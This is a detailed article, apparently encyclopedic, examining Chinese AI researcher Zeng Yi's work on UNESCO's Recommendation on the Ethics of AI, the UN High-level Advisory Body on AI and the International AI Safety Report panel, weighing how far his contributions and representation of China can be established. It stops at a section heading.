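# Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on UNESCO, UN and international AI expert bodies

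## Who Zeng Yi is and how the three bodies choose their members

Zeng Yi is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Zeng is the family name, and most English documents print the name as Yi Zeng. Since 2020 Zeng has sat on three international expert bodies. The Ad Hoc Expert Group wrote the first drafts of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) advised the UN Secretary-General on how the world might govern AI. The third is the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of research on general-purpose AI that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

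These bodies publish joint texts and seldom record who proposed what, which makes it easy to give Zeng too much credit. Because the Academy belongs to the Chinese state, it is also easy to assume that Zeng represents Beijing in every seat. How Zeng got each seat and what sort of record each body keeps help show what Zeng contributed and whether a given seat is Beijing's.

### Zeng's career and institutions

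Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, which borrows designs from neuroscience. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, describes Zeng as the leader of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, a "spiking" neural network. Artificial neurons in such a network send each other brief pulses, roughly as biological neurons do, whereas those in the usual kind of network pass continuous numbers. The stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

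By 2018 Zeng was also working on ethics. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared the codes that research institutes, governments and companies had begun to publish, and found that they differed in the topics they covered and emphasized. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate institution despite the similar name, released a code of Zeng's own, the Beijing AI Principles. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*, the 15 principles call for AI that serves humanity, fits human values and promotes sustainable development. A clause on long-term planning encourages research into the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

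Zeng's role in that text is fairly well supported. A note to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) identifies Zeng as lead drafter, though this copy is on the website of a centre that Zeng directs. The state news agency Xinhua's report of the launch, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), describes a joint release by the Beijing Academy, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. So even the document most closely tied to Zeng's name belonged to a group of institutions.

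The Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in November 1949, is a state institution under the State Council, China's cabinet. In many countries a national academy is mainly a society of eminent scholars, but this one had about 71,300 staff in 2023, working in more than a hundred research institutes. It also advises the state on science and technology at the highest level. A professor at its Institute of Automation therefore works for a state institution, but that doesn't make the professor a government official or determine on whose behalf the professor speaks at a UNESCO or UN meeting.

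Zeng has also held posts with closer ties to government than the professorship. Zeng's own list of posts, on the BrainCog project's website, includes membership since 2019 of the National Governance Committee of Next Generation Artificial Intelligence, under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Leverhulme Centre counts Zeng among the main drafters of the national governance principles for AI. In 2020 Zeng joined the AI committee of the national commission on science and technology ethics and became a "consultation expert" for China's National Commission for UNESCO, which links the country to the agency. Zeng was appointed to UNESCO's drafting group the same year. From 2021 Zeng chaired the Academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI.

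Zeng also had foreign ties, some of them older than the UNESCO seat. BrainCog lists Zeng as a member of two World Economic Forum councils between 2018 and 2020 and, from 2018 to 2021, of the advisory board for a Cambridge project on AGI and its risks. Zeng has also served since 2019 on the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI in health. None of this proves why UNESCO or the UN picked Zeng, but by 2020 Zeng would have been easy to find for anyone seeking a Chinese computer scientist with a record in AI ethics who was known both to the ministry in Beijing and to researchers in Britain.

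Zeng's later institutions deal more with safety. Zeng is the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore government conference on AI, lists the second post. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists Zeng as director of a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human interests. Zeng is also a non-resident senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and has briefed the Security Council on AI, according to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*.

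### How the bodies filled their seats

UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, chose the 24 members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives geographical balance across the agency's regions as the basis for selection. The Secretary-General's office chose the Advisory Body's 39 members from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, which does not state who nominated each person. Zeng, a colleague or the Chinese government may have submitted Zeng's nomination.

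For the Safety Report's panel, by contrast, each government invited to the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, nominates its own member, as do the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN. The July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* shows Zeng as China's member. Of the three bodies, this is the only one for which the record clearly shows that Beijing chose him.

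| | Ad Hoc Expert Group | Advisory Body | Expert Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Appointed March 2020; finished its draft on 7 September 2020 | Twelve months from 26 October 2023 | Set up after the November 2023 summit; membership list last updated July 2025 |
| Task | Draft a standard on the ethics of AI | Analyse and recommend ways to govern AI internationally | Advise the chair on the content of the Safety Report |
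| Size | 24 people | 39 people from 33 countries | 33 seats: 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Who chose the members | UNESCO's Director-General | The UN Secretary-General, from over 2,000 nominations | Each government or organisation, for its own seat |
| Capacity | Independent experts | Personal capacity | Nominated representatives |
| Result | Two drafts of the Recommendation, which member states then negotiated and adopted in November 2021 | An interim report, then a final report in September 2024 | No text of its own; advice on the Safety Report, whose interim version came out in May 2024 and first full edition in January 2025 |

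Several people besides Zeng served on more than one of the three bodies. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who chaired UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist who served on it, both later joined the Advisory Body. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, sat with Zeng on the Advisory Body and then on the Safety Report's panel. Any of these people could have carried a phrase from one body's text to the next.

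Other Chinese members of these and similar bodies came from outside the Academy. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists one other member from a Chinese institution, Zhang Linghan, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law. NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* reports that the 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 included two from China, Song Haitao and Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian. Zeng is not on that panel.

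### Independent experts, nominees and delegates

Official documents call nearly all of these people "experts", even though they hold their seats on different terms. Zeng has held seats under four different sets of terms over time.

An independent expert, in UNESCO's sense, answers to nobody for the content of the draft. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), UNESCO's background paper for the Ad Hoc Expert Group, states that the group alone decides the draft's content and structure. According to the same paragraph, representatives of the member states negotiate and agree on the final text, which means they could remove what the experts wrote.

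Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, which means that they spoke for themselves and not for a state or employer, though their ties to either could still influence them. They included the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, Singapore's chief AI officer, the chief technology officer of OpenAI and, as co-chair, a senior vice president of Google. Under the rule, the report did not commit members' governments to anything, and members did not have to clear each sentence with them. Zeng's position, as a professor at a state academy with a seat on a ministry's committee, was fairly ordinary in that group.

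A government nominee is someone a government has put forward for a seat, whether or not that person speaks for the government. The Safety Report's panel includes both officials and researchers. In July 2025 the American nominee was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce and the French nominee was the national coordinator for AI, while India, Spain and China had nominated researchers. The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* reported that China had nominated Zeng "as its representative", and the panel's official description also uses the word "representatives". This is good evidence that the Chinese government wanted Zeng on the panel, but no evidence of whether Zeng's comments to Bengio were the government's.

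A state delegate speaks for a government. Although UNESCO formally called the intergovernmental meeting that negotiated the Recommendation in April and June 2021 a committee of "technical and legal experts", its members were state delegates. About 300 participants from 102 member states and a number of observers attended, and delegates proposed amendments in their countries' names. *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, places Zeng in this stage too, "as a representative of China".

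If that is right, Zeng worked on the same text twice within about a year, first without instructions and then on behalf of a state. Any change he made in 2020 would then have to be read quite differently from one he made in 2021.

### Judging one member's share of a joint text

The best evidence comes from comparing successive drafts. This shows when a passage was added or removed, and therefore whether the experts, UNESCO's staff or the states controlled the text at the time, but it seldom shows who had the idea.

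The preamble to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which the experts finished in May 2020, mentions a handful of existing codes, among them the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018. The web address for those principles belongs to Zeng's own Institute of Automation, so he may have proposed the reference. But the experts may instead have copied it from the background paper that UNESCO's staff prepared for them in April, which lists the principles among its sources, next to codes from Google, IBM and Sony. The surviving background paper is a revised version dated 10 April, when the group had been at work for some days, so a member could have asked for the addition. By June 2021, when the states moved the list of codes from the preamble to an annex, the Harmonious Principles were no longer on it. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on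 the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the experts' revision of 7 September, would show whether they were removed before or after that date. Any later change was made by UNESCO's staff or the states.

Guessing at Zeng's contributions from vocabulary is even riskier. The May 2020 draft includes "living in harmony" among its values, and the idea has a documented African source, although harmony is also a favourite term in Chinese political writing. When the British delegation asked in 2021 what the corresponding paragraph was based on, the answer in the rapporteur's report was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The word "harmony" could still have come from somewhere else.

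In a news item about the 2020 hearings, UNESCO (2020) listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the academic institutions that gave their views. An idea from the Academy could therefore have reached the draft without going through Zeng.

Official meeting reports are reliable about what they cover, but they attribute positions to states rather than people, and they cover disagreements best. The rapporteur's 2021 report identifies Russia, Iran, Britain, Singapore, Japan and a few others, often because those delegations asked to have an objection recorded. China is not among them, but the report describes only a fraction of the amendments delegations proposed, which numbered more than 300 for 108 paragraphs in the June consultations alone. China may have proposed little, withdrawn what it proposed or got what it wanted without a dispute. Official pages about a body's internal organisation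 can show who had an opportunity to influence a text, but not who contributed which wording. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* lists Zeng as one of six coordinators of the drafting group's working groups, but not as one of its elected officers.

The procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) allow the text to note dissenting views where the experts do not agree.

A member's own account and the biographies that institutions print deserve less weight. They can establish that somebody held a post, but they are poor evidence of influence, since the member usually supplies the wording and has no reason to play down the role. Agreement among half a dozen institutions adds little, because they are mostly repeating the same list. Biographies also go out of date. SCAI's biography of April 2025 still lists Zeng as an expert of the Advisory Body, whose twelve-month term had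 ended the previous October.

The evidence that Zeng represented China in the 2021 negotiations is relatively weak, because it comes only from the page of Zeng's own centre. The rapporteur's report lists the meeting's officers but not its ordinary delegates. The claim is still probably true, since it is specific, could be refuted by a list of participants, and fits with Zeng's advisory post at the National Commission for UNESCO. The centre's page doesn't describe what Zeng said in those sessions.

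## Drafting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all member states, told the Director-General to prepare a standard on the ethics of AI. Two years later it adopted the standard as a recommendation, which states don't ratify and which does not bind them. UNESCO invites them to turn the recommendation's principles into law or policy and to report on what they have done, generally every four years.

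### From background paper to adopted text

The 24 members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group started work at the end of March 2020. The pandemic ruled out meeting in person, so they wrote their first version online in about six weeks. They could draw on a background paper from UNESCO's staff, which contained an outline of the document, tables of principles from other codes, and three proposed "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The version of 15 May had six values and twelve principles. The new values were human dignity, trustworthiness and "living in harmony".

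UNESCO put this version out for comment from June to August. It received more than 800 responses online, more than 500 people joined regional video meetings, and about 500 took part in workshops that partner organisations ran. According to UNESCO, these produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts had only August and the first days of September to deal with them. Two dozen people can hardly have weighed each comment in that time, so whoever sorted and summarised them probably had real influence on the second draft. That draft, dated 7 September 2020, had four values and ten principles.

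UNESCO then asked governments for written comments by 31 December. Forty-eight member states and two observers replied, some proposing replacement wording. UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working the replies into a new text, which went to the intergovernmental meeting.

The meeting's first session, held online from 26 to 30 April and chaired by Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, covered only a very small part of the document. To speed things up, the states agreed to discuss only amendments that were highly important to a country, concerned the substance and did not make the text less effective. They also added 12 days of consultations, spread over three weeks between the two sessions, in which 130 experts from 70 countries dealt with over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. Each country could explain its proposals, and many withdrew those that found no support. The consultations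 could not make decisions, so the states approved the paragraphs one by one in the second session, from 21 to 25 June. Al Mulla held delegations to the deadlines and refused to open discussion on late amendments from Iran and Russia.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, the date given in the adopting clause of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) and on the cover of the edition UNESCO published in 2022. A UNESCO web page gives 24 November, perhaps because the conference closed that day.

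### Zeng as drafter and as representative

The claim that Zeng went on to represent China comes from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, whose page refers to the "intergovernmental consultation process". This could mean the two formal sessions, the consultations between them, or even the preparation of written comments, if China sent any.

In any of these cases, Zeng could no longer argue for a sentence simply because it seemed right to him. If Beijing disliked a paragraph he had helped write, he would have had to argue against it or stay silent. Beijing would have gained a negotiator who knew why the experts had written each paragraph as they did.

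Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the chair of the expert group, also took part in 2021, but even she could only explain the draft at that stage, while state representatives could propose changes to it. When some states worried that a paragraph in the preamble replaced law with ethics, she assured them that the experts had not intended this. The delegates still insisted on a clear order, with human rights law first and ethical principles as guidance.

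It is unclear how China used that power. UNESCO's rapporteur never names China, but refers several times to "a few Member States" without identifying them. One such group wanted more references to peace, security and stability, and another wanted protection against "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that one country imposes by itself. Iran "and others" pressed for a mention of the right to development. China has long supported these last two causes at the UN and may well have been among the states pressing for them. Even if it was, that would not show what part Zeng played.

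### What changed between the drafts

UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the states approved on 25 June, can be compared with the experts' two versions.

| Passage | Experts, May 2020 | Experts, September 2020 | States, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious AI Principles | Named in the preamble | Named in the preamble | Not named |
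| Value about living together | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
| Research on the risks of "long-term AI" | In the safety principle | Not in the safety principle | Not in the safety principle |
| Life-and-death decisions | No rule among the principles | A human has the final decision | The same, extended to decisions that are hard to reverse; as a rule, no handing over to AI |
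| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No rule among the principles | No rule among the principles | AI should not serve either purpose |
| Voluntary application | Not stated | Not stated | Stated |

The sentence on long-term AI may be the best candidate for a contribution by Zeng. In the May version, the experts asked for continuous support for "strategic research on potential safety and security risks" of different approaches to long-term AI, to avoid catastrophic harms. The wording is close to the long-term planning clause in Zeng's Beijing AI Principles. In the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's English text, that clause encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, then calls for "strategic designs".

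Shared vocabulary is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because several fairly unusual elements appear together and few AI ethics documents of the time dealt with catastrophic harm from future systems. Zeng also later named an institution the Center for Long-term AI. Still, another member with the same interests could have written the sentence, or borrowed it from the Beijing text. Whoever wrote it, the experts left it out of the safety principle in September, before governments began negotiating the draft Recommendation.

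### The Harmonious AI Principles

The September draft still mentions the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in its preamble, so the experts kept the reference in both of their versions. The reference disappeared later, while UNESCO's staff and then the states controlled the text.

The September preamble names seven codes from companies, professional bodies and civil society, including the Montreal Declaration, the Toronto Declaration, the tenets of the Partnership on AI and the Harmonious Principles. The states moved the list to an annex in June because long lists go out of date and always leave somebody out, while Iran wanted it deleted altogether. The Recommendation itself therefore names no private codes. But the annex has only six of the seven, so someone removed the Harmonious Principles separately, either before or during the move. It may have been a delegation that objected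 to a Chinese text, or an editor who thought that one institute's web page did not belong beside the others.

Whether the reference reflects Zeng's influence depends on who wrote the principles, and the evidence that Zeng did is circumstantial. The principles' web address is on the server of the Institute of Automation's centre for brain-inspired intelligence. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a profile from Zeng's 2018–2020 fellowship, lists Zeng as the centre's deputy director and gives an address on the same server for Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine.

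Slides for a talk give a further hint about who wrote the principles. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) listed schools of thought about what AI should be and said who was behind most of them. He attributed "Trustworthy AI" to the European Union's expert group and "AI for (Social) Good" to Microsoft. He named no one for "Harmonious AI", which appeared with the phrase "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis", an echo of the talk's title. A speaker might well leave his own idea unattributed. Zeng is the most likely author, though someone else at the centre could have written the principles. The reference is good evidence that work from Zeng's centre reached the experts' draft, but not that Zeng put it there.

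### "Harmony" and Ubuntu

The staff's background paper did not propose harmony as a value. "Living in harmony" appeared among the values after a group that included Zeng met. China's national principles for AI include "harmony and human-friendly", as Zeng (2021) pointed out in an essay on international cooperation. The states then negotiated the text and dropped "harmony" from the value's name. This sequence could suggest that Zeng introduced a Chinese idea and other governments rejected it, but that account may be too neat.

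The rapporteur's report contradicts the first half of this story. It traces the paragraph explaining the value, paragraph 23, to Ubuntu, and cites three scholars of African thought, one of whom expresses the idea as "I am, because we are". The paragraph's central claim, that each person is part of a "greater whole" and that harm to some people diminishes that whole, was already in the experts' version of May 2020. A South African philosopher chaired the group, so Ubuntu had at least as obvious a route into the draft as any Chinese idea.

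This settles where the idea in the paragraph came from, but not who chose the word "harmony" for the heading. Zeng's essay, published in February 2021 after a shorter Chinese version in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, makes that harder to determine. Zeng wrote that the concept is common in Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and African philosophy, and that each culture's understanding enriches the others, but did not mention the Recommendation. If several members of the group could each connect the word with their own tradition, any of them might have suggested it, and the rest would have had little reason to object.

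The second half of the story is doubtful too, because the editors in 2021 changed more than the title. In September the experts had asked for a search for "non-conflictual, peaceful relations, tending towards consensus with others". The approved text asks for peaceful relations and care for others but doesn't mention consensus. The greater whole now "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", and new phrases protect human rights, freedom and "autonomous decision-making". These changes suggest a worry that governments could use the value to demand conformity. That worry would apply to harmony from any tradition, although delegates may also have had China in mind.

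### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The best-known sentence in the Recommendation is at the end of paragraph 26, on proportionality: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse because of it. Many readers took the sentence to be about China. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. UNESCO's officials, including Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for the agency on the text, avoided naming any country or company. In South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Ramos called these technologies invasive and a violation of human rights.

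Paragraph 26 of the September draft does not contain this sentence. Someone added it after the experts had handed over their text, so Zeng did not write it as a member of the group. The April session does not seem to have reached paragraph 26, since the later consultations began there. The sentence was therefore probably added either in the staff's revision in early 2021, which drew on comments from 48 states, or in the negotiations of May and June. The rapporteur does not say who proposed it.

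The rapporteur also records no objection, from China or anyone else. A government that strongly opposed the sentence would probably have asked for a note, since delegations did so on far smaller matters. Russia, for example, had it put on record that "Ethical Impact Assessment" should not have capital letters. But a government could have objected in the consultations, found little support and dropped the matter, and the report would not show it.

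China joined the consensus in November and gave up little by accepting the sentence. The paragraph defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so any government can maintain that its own systems are neither.

Zeng had criticised one sort of surveillance in China before the negotiations began. The February 2021 essay describes Chinese schools and universities that used AI to read students' facial expressions in class. Zeng wrote that this infringed students' privacy and harmed their relations with teachers, and that the practice stopped after education departments and members of the public spoke out. Zeng did not want a complete ban on AI in schools, and approvingly mentioned its use against bullying in Japan. These views on classrooms are a poor guide to what Zeng would have said about police surveillance.

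### Voluntary application, life and death, and legal personality

Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis" to the clause in which the General Conference recommends the text to its members. Several delegations thought the words unnecessary, since a recommendation is not binding, but they agreed. When the delegates later discussed the duties of businesses, the consensus was against weakening the language much further, partly because the text was now expressly voluntary. Russia still entered a reservation about the difficulty of carrying out parts of the text.

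The states went further than the experts on life-and-death decisions. The September draft required "final human determination" in such cases, which would allow an AI system to recommend a course of action as long as a person decided. The approved text keeps this rule and extends it to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Its paragraph on human oversight adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, which the paragraph does not list.

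The states also kept a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system with that status could be held liable for harm in place of the people who built or used it. The provision fits a principle the experts had held since May 2020, that it should always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. Support for the provision was strong, and only Japan is on record with a reservation. It argued that the question should be left open because there was no international consensus on it and it might matter in future.

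### Zeng's work on implementation

UNESCO promised member states two methods for applying the Recommendation, one for assessing a country's readiness and one for assessing the ethical effects of an AI system. The states insisted that both be for "interested" governments only.

Zeng's centre announced four projects of its own in 2022, describing them as a voluntary contribution:

- AI Governance Online is a self-assessment service for companies, governments and the public, with the Recommendation at its core. A related project, Linking AI Principles, added the Recommendation to the codes that it compares.
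- The AI for SDGs Think Tank collects examples of AI that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- The Cultural Interactions Engine uses language processing and machine learning to find links between sites on UNESCO's World Heritage List.
- The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory draws on published research to judge whether the benefits of AI models justify their carbon emissions.

The observatory has the clearest basis in the Recommendation, under which everyone involved with AI should reduce its carbon footprint. The think tank already existed, and the centre was adding cases to it. The announcement is good evidence of what Zeng wanted to do with the Recommendation, but it contains no figures for users or results, and UNESCO did not commission the work.

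## Advising the United Nations on how to govern AI

On 18 July 2023, Zeng briefed the Security Council at its first debate on AI, three months before the Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body. His speech is the clearest evidence of what he wants from the UN, because he gave it alone and the UN keeps a verbatim record of Council meetings. It is therefore a useful check on the joint report that he and 38 other people issued a year later.

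### The Security Council briefing

Britain held the Council's presidency that month and called the debate. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke first, followed by two outside experts: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng. Zeng introduced his speech as a "personal view", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government later in the meeting and thanked both experts. Zeng was, at least formally, more clearly separate from the Chinese government here than in most of his other roles.

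Much of the speech was about trust. Zeng said that current AI, including generative AI, processes information and seems intelligent but has no real understanding, so people cannot trust it as a responsible agent that helps them make decisions. He therefore argued that AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions. He also said it should not automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, because it could exploit human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. Zeng objected to chatbots that write "I think" or "I suggest" because, he said, there is no "I" in the model.

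Zeng's premise that AI systems lack understanding is contestable, and he was describing the models of 2023, but the rules don't really depend on it. A government could accept that an AI system fully understands a negotiation and still refuse to let it negotiate, because the system cannot be held accountable for the result.

Zeng told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses, and such AI would not even know what death is. This claim is hard to assess because he did not explain how manipulation would lead to extinction. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He added that people may need to change how they treat one another and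 other species. He may have meant that a superintelligence could learn from how humans treat weaker creatures, but he did not say so.

Zeng asked for "adequate, effective and responsible" human control of weapons. Control would not meet that standard if the operator had more information than he or she could process. Zeng also said that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres had just asked for something similar, and had gone further by calling for a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Zeng said only that the world had not reached a broad enough consensus on such weapons.

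Zeng said "we have already affirmed" that nobody can win a nuclear war and that countries should never start one. The five permanent members of the Security Council had jointly said this in January 2022, so his "we" referred to a group of governments, which fits badly with a personal view.

Zeng proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts can agree more easily on scientific and technical points and then help governments decide. He also said the UN "must play a central role" in setting up a framework for AI development and governance. Guterres had announced the Advisory Body earlier in the same meeting, so Zeng's speech did not prompt its creation, though the speech may have helped him get a seat on it.

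The next day the state-run newspaper Global Times printed Zeng's own text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). It makes the same points in slightly different words. For example, it warns that automated diplomacy could be catastrophic but leaves out the explanation about deception and distrust.

### How the Advisory Body worked

The UN called for candidates for its High-level Advisory Body on AI in August 2023. Under the terms of reference, printed in the body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), both member states and the public could nominate people, so either could have nominated Zeng. Draft UN slides with the same title as the report give a figure of over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The United Nations page gives a figure of over 2,000 nominations, but some people may have been nominated more than once.

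The terms provided for 38 members and a secretary, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Carme Artigas and James Manyika were the co-chairs, and Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake were the co-rapporteurs. Neither Zeng nor Zhang Linghan, the other member from a Chinese institution, held any of these posts.

The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI first met online on 27 October 2023 and in person in New York on 7 and 8 December. Their *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* came out that month, less than two months after they started. It set out five principles, among them that AI governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members saw their task as both deciding how to govern AI as it then was and preparing institutions for faster change.

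They spent the first half of 2024 on consultations. More than 500 experts took part in 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects, and over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions. The members met again in Geneva in March and in Singapore at the end of May, then drafted the final report in under three months. The report came out on 19 September.

A member could influence the text at the three in-person meetings, in more than 40 working-group meetings or during drafting. No individual names appear in the recommendations.

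The consultations probably gave little support to Zeng's fears about extinction. In May 2024 the UN polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about harms that might grow over the next 18 months. Some 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75 per cent about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half felt that way about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category that included loss of human control. But the poll's 18-month horizon was too short to test Zeng's argument about superintelligence, which concerned a problem that might take decades to solve.

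### The seven recommendations

Three days after the final report came out, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN slides list which of the seven proposals governments took up.

| Recommendation | Main tasks | Response in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual reports on AI's capabilities and risks; quarterly digests on AI for development; special reports on new risks | Governments agreed to set it up |
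| Policy dialogue | Twice-yearly meetings of governments and others to compare rules, share serious incidents and discuss the panel's reports | Governments agreed to start one |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems; a search for gaps | A call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Links between training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data | Not on the UN's list of proposals taken up |
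| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack computing power, data or testing tools | A request for voluntary financing options |
| Data framework | Common rules on the origin and use of training data; model agreements for sharing it | General references to data governance |
| AI office | A small office under the Secretary-General to support the other six and coordinate the UN's work | A request for a proposal, building on the technology envoy's office |

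Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body had also been invited to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but its members decided not to recommend one for the time being. In the final report, they wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

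The members also doubted that the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. They expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons, which also depend on particular materials that states largely control.

The members did leave open the possibility of an agency. Governments might need one if developers were about to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. The members admitted that any response might come too late once such a threat appeared, and they proposed that the scientific panel watch for such threats. This is a relatively weak answer because the panel could miss the signs. Its listed tasks are to write reports, and it has no right to inspect a company's models.

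The body's membership is also open to criticism. In a press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the UN called it the world's "first and most representative expert group". Yet its members included executives of Google and OpenAI, although the body itself objected in its report to the concentration of decisions in the technology sector. Members served in a personal capacity, but this only partly meets the objection because executives keep their company salaries and shares.

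The UN has a better case on geography. The members came from 33 countries, while 118 countries had no part in any of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's. Members also criticised large companies in public, even though executives served alongside them. One member, Nazneen Rajani, wrote an article for Fortune with a headline about Big Tech and rich nations hijacking AI development.

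Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights in digital policy, was fairly positive in its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). It had welcomed the body as a "potentially generative and useful opening" for the UN to lead on coordination. It was not a neutral judge, since it had supported the members' work throughout the year.

### Zeng's speech and the joint report

According to a statement at the front of the final report, the text represents a "majority consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, so it is limited evidence of any single member's views. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous", though the Chinese edition, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), translates it literally.

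Readers can reasonably infer that Zeng broadly supported the report, but not that he favoured any particular recommendation, let alone proposed it. The word "majority" suggests that some members were overruled on some points, and Zeng may have been one of them.

The UN slides list four articles that members published around the launch, including one by Anna Christmann about her experience as the only German member. None is by Zeng, although the list may not be complete. Without an account of the discussions by Zeng, the speech of July 2023 is the best evidence.

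In both the speech and the report, experts establish the facts before governments decide. The scientific panel and the policy dialogue would follow that order. Zeng had also complained that most work on AI for the UN's development goals went into education and health, with very little on biodiversity, climate or peace. The panel's quarterly digests are meant to focus on areas that "may be under-served". Neither similarity shows that Zeng influenced the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had already made the first idea familiar, and Guterres cited it as a model at the same Council meeting. The second idea, concern for neglected goals, is routine at the UN.

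Zeng had asked for more on security than the report recommended. The report's seven proposals do not include a Security Council working group, and the members wanted the new AI office to focus on civilian uses.

The members' report differs more from Zeng's own statements on extinction. He had told the Council that near-term AI, too, could cause it. The members wrote that they had spoken with people who feared "even extinction", but they chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science". A footnote refers to a public statement on AI risk that Zeng had signed.

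The mention of superintelligence as a possible reason to create an agency is closer to Zeng's view. But Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who has long funded research on the dangers of superintelligence, was also a member and had at least as much reason to ask for that mention.

### One platform or many

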